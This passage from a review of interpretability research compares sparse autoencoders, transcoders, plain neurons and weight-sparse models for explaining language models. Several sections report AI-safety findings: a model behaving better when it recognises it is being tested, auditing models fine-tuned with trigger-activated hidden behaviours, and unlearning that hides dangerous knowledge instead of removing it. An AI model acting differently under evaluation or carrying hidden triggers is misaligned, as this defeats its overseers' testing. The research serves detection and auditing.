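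The team had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to learn accidental differences between the training sets. But the linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

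A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information, though it is less clear why. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such concept and the linear probe was combining many other concepts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the team had used SAE features to find formatting differences between the datasets, such as prompts that end in brackets, and removed those differences before training the probes.

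This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but other groups had reported similar results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at finding spurious correlations and low-quality data, where SAEs had initially looked promising. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well on the professor-and-nurse task, which makes SHIFT's success there less impressive.

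The DeepMind team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority. They doubted that SAEs or related tools such as transcoders would transform interpretability, but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained failures. Their experiment tested features as detectors, which have to track a whole category of inputs. It did not test them as parts of a circuit, which has to contain whatever produces a particular output. Information missing from the features is a problem for both uses.

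### A more pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team announced a broader change. They would stop pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering and work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence safe. They would measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those failed.

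The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. They had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, partly to reduce reconstruction error, without knowing how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. In hindsight, they thought they would have learned more, and sooner, from proxy tasks.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrated the new approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers solved a practical problem without tracing a circuit. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

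A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this standard favors research that does well on the task, which may not be the research that produces understanding. Interpretability methods have extra overhead, but researchers judge them against methods that treat the model as a black box. DeepMind's team did not say that ambitious reverse-engineering should end, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the field's effort it deserves. Either way, a poor record on practical tasks does not show which units best describe a model's computation.

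### Circuits of plain neurons

Arora and colleagues addressed that question in January 2026. They argued that earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are by measuring them in the wrong place. Marks and colleagues, for example, had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the block has projected its neurons back to the size of the residual stream. That output is a sum over neurons:

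$$m = \sum_k h_k w_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, and $w_k$ is the fixed vector that it writes. Suppose a neuron writes (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its activation rises by 2. The projection turns this single change into a change in all four output coordinates. A circuit made of output coordinates therefore needs four nodes to describe one neuron's change, and each node also contains contributions from every other neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 4,096 output coordinates mixes 14,336 neurons.

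Training also makes concepts more likely to align with individual neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No comparable function acts on the individual coordinates of the output.

On the four subject–verb agreement tasks, neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With integrated gradients as the ranking method, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model during the backward pass, closed this gap. Circuits of about 200 neurons then had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than the alternatives when the researchers ranked nodes without corrupted prompts.

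These figures describe lists of nodes. To test the connections, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and removed edges between them. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than a person could read.

They also used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat Lindsey and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment on state capitals, with 50 questions. For the question about Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a large enough effect and selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "states" changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, as it had in Haiku.

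One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, had an especially large effect. Changing it alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 examples.

The experiment shows that individual neurons can control a step in the model's reasoning, and that researchers can find them without training a dictionary. The similarity to Haiku's circuit is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out more than 90% of the neurons they had traced. Some neuron descriptions also matched their groups only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons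 for a person to interpret easily, and they later built a system to group and describe them automatically.

### What a single neuron does

Whether neurons can replace features depends partly on how many neurons researchers can understand. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are interpretable and that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

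Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Cammarata had studied with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. The network's last layer also contained almost no interpretable neurons. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car instead of one. They did not combine unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts they would.

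Cammarata also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model. Like many current models, it has gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two signals:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The vectors $g$ and $u$ are learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor works like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata calls these two cases the neuron's poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

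The estimate depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as growth from one idea to the next, but someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying much on the exact percentages.

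In November, his colleagues published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model divides its MLP blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

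To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model activate it and which later parts use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. One neuron, for instance, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tracing is a better test than reading the texts that activate a neuron, because texts that look unrelated may lead to the same computation.

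AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** the researchers ablated the neuron and then substituted activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
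- **Writing new text:** from the description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of these tests because it checks the description against the model's predictions. Detection is easier, so its 95% result overstates how precise the descriptions are. For example, if a neuron fires only on the Los Angeles Lakers, the description "basketball" would be enough to distinguish the passages that activate it from random text, but it would be much harder to distinguish them from passages about other basketball teams.

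In the same month, two posts on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog focused on what neurons write to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that is active in questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. It comes from the same set of descriptions that Arora and colleagues used to label their circuit, so those labels may also have missed what some neurons do.

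Shone and Dunlap used such output readings, together with experiments that switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, to answer three common objections to neurons:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **The meaning of a direction changes between layers.** A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
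- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure has a narrower meaning than Cammarata's 90% because it concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron that contributed one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others would still pass. But for explaining a particular answer, only that occasion matters. The result on facts agrees with Arora and colleagues' circuit, in which many neurons contributed to the answer but a person could still recognise the steps.

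### Neurons in safety work

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on the kinds of practical task where SAEs had disappointed. A Claude agent or a similarity search selected neurons based on the text that activates them and the concepts their output vectors represent, without needing a dictionary or labelled examples. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

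Trained classifiers again did better at detection, as they did in DeepMind's result for SAEs. The main advantage of neurons here is that they come with the model, so trying them takes much less work.

To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that researchers had trained to have flaws, including hidden behaviours set off by a trigger and broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow task. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons' existing functions, which would explain why neuron descriptions from the original model remained useful.

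They also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the model's answers could easily miss this difference, so this finding is a stronger argument for looking inside the model than the detection results are.

### How many neurons, and on which text

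Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a model may use too many of them for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

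The reply also questions Goodfire's main figure. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has one shared expert that processes every token, and they left its neurons untouched. Including those neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss limit.

Some of the apparent clarity of expert neurons may also come from the router, since a neuron that receives only certain kinds of token will look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

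These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement, because the counts cover everything that affects the model's predictions for a token, while an agreement circuit only has to explain the choice between two verb forms. The counts suggest that a complete account of a single token would be enormous, even if each part were clear.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the text it tested. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that they have not yet seen, so a description should also hold on unusual inputs. The post suggests trying jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters particularly for rare modes,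 which have little effect on average loss but could be important in an attack.

### The case for learned features

In Anthropic's 2025 evaluation, Ameisen and colleagues found that replacement models built from the learned features of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than a baseline that kept only neurons above an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this was not the relevant comparison, because neither the threshold nor the baseline used the attribution method that selects features for a graph.

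Activation is a poor guide to a neuron's importance, as the experiment on Kobe Bryant showed for SAE features. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and each unit adds 0.1 to the answer's logit, while another has an activation of 1 and each unit adds 2. An activation threshold of 3 would keep the first neuron and discard the second, even though the second contributes four times as much to the logit (2 versus 0.5).

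Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features on a narrow grammatical choice, but did not run CLTs on the same model and prompts. Their results are therefore good evidence that neurons can match SAEs on that task. Their study of state capitals shows only that neurons can support an explanation similar to the one from a CLT, and does not show that the neuron explanation can be as short.

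CLTs produce shorter graphs because one feature can stand for a chain of neurons in different layers, as in the Copenhagen example. Haiku's largest CLT averaged 235 active features per token across the whole model, while in Goodfire's test 320 expert neurons remained active in every layer. These counts come from different models and tests, and the CLT left about a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained, so comparing them doesn't establish which description is better. Still, someone might accept an approximate copy to get a shorter graph.

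A CLT can misrepresent the model by merging steps that the model performs separately. Neurons can't introduce this error because they are the model's own units, and they leave no reconstruction error. But they recur even less often than SAE features across examples of the same task, and a person still has to group many of them before a graph is readable. On the benchmark that tests for single variables, SAE features had no advantage over plain coordinates, so the benefit of learned features probably depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

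A fair comparison would trace neurons, SAE features and CLT features in one model, on the same prompts, with the same attribution method and the same ablation. It would report how faithful each circuit is at a given number of nodes and edges, with error nodes both included and removed. It would also test whether people or models given the labels can predict the results of new interventions. Smith and colleagues point out that an average over randomly chosen features can hide a few that are hard to interpret but active very often, and they suggest giving more weight to frequent features. The comparison should also include the compute used to train the dictionaries, since tracing neurons doesn't require that training.

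### Training models with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This method limits how many connections each neuron has, whereas an SAE limits how many features are active at once.

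The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple coding tasks while replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when the rest of the network was ablated, but not when these few connections were removed.

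Another circuit averaged a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text to track how deeply a list was nested. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. As with the Python dictionary task in Gemma 2, understanding the circuit let the researchers predict an error they did not already know about.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is far too few for a current language model.

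Arora and colleagues note that mainstream models are becoming sparser for other reasons, since a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its neurons on each token. This saves compute but doesn't limit each neuron's connections, so it may not make circuits much smaller. Gao and colleagues also tried their method on an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The early results were promising, but the sparse model is a copy, so researchers have to check how closely it follows the original, as they do with a CLT.
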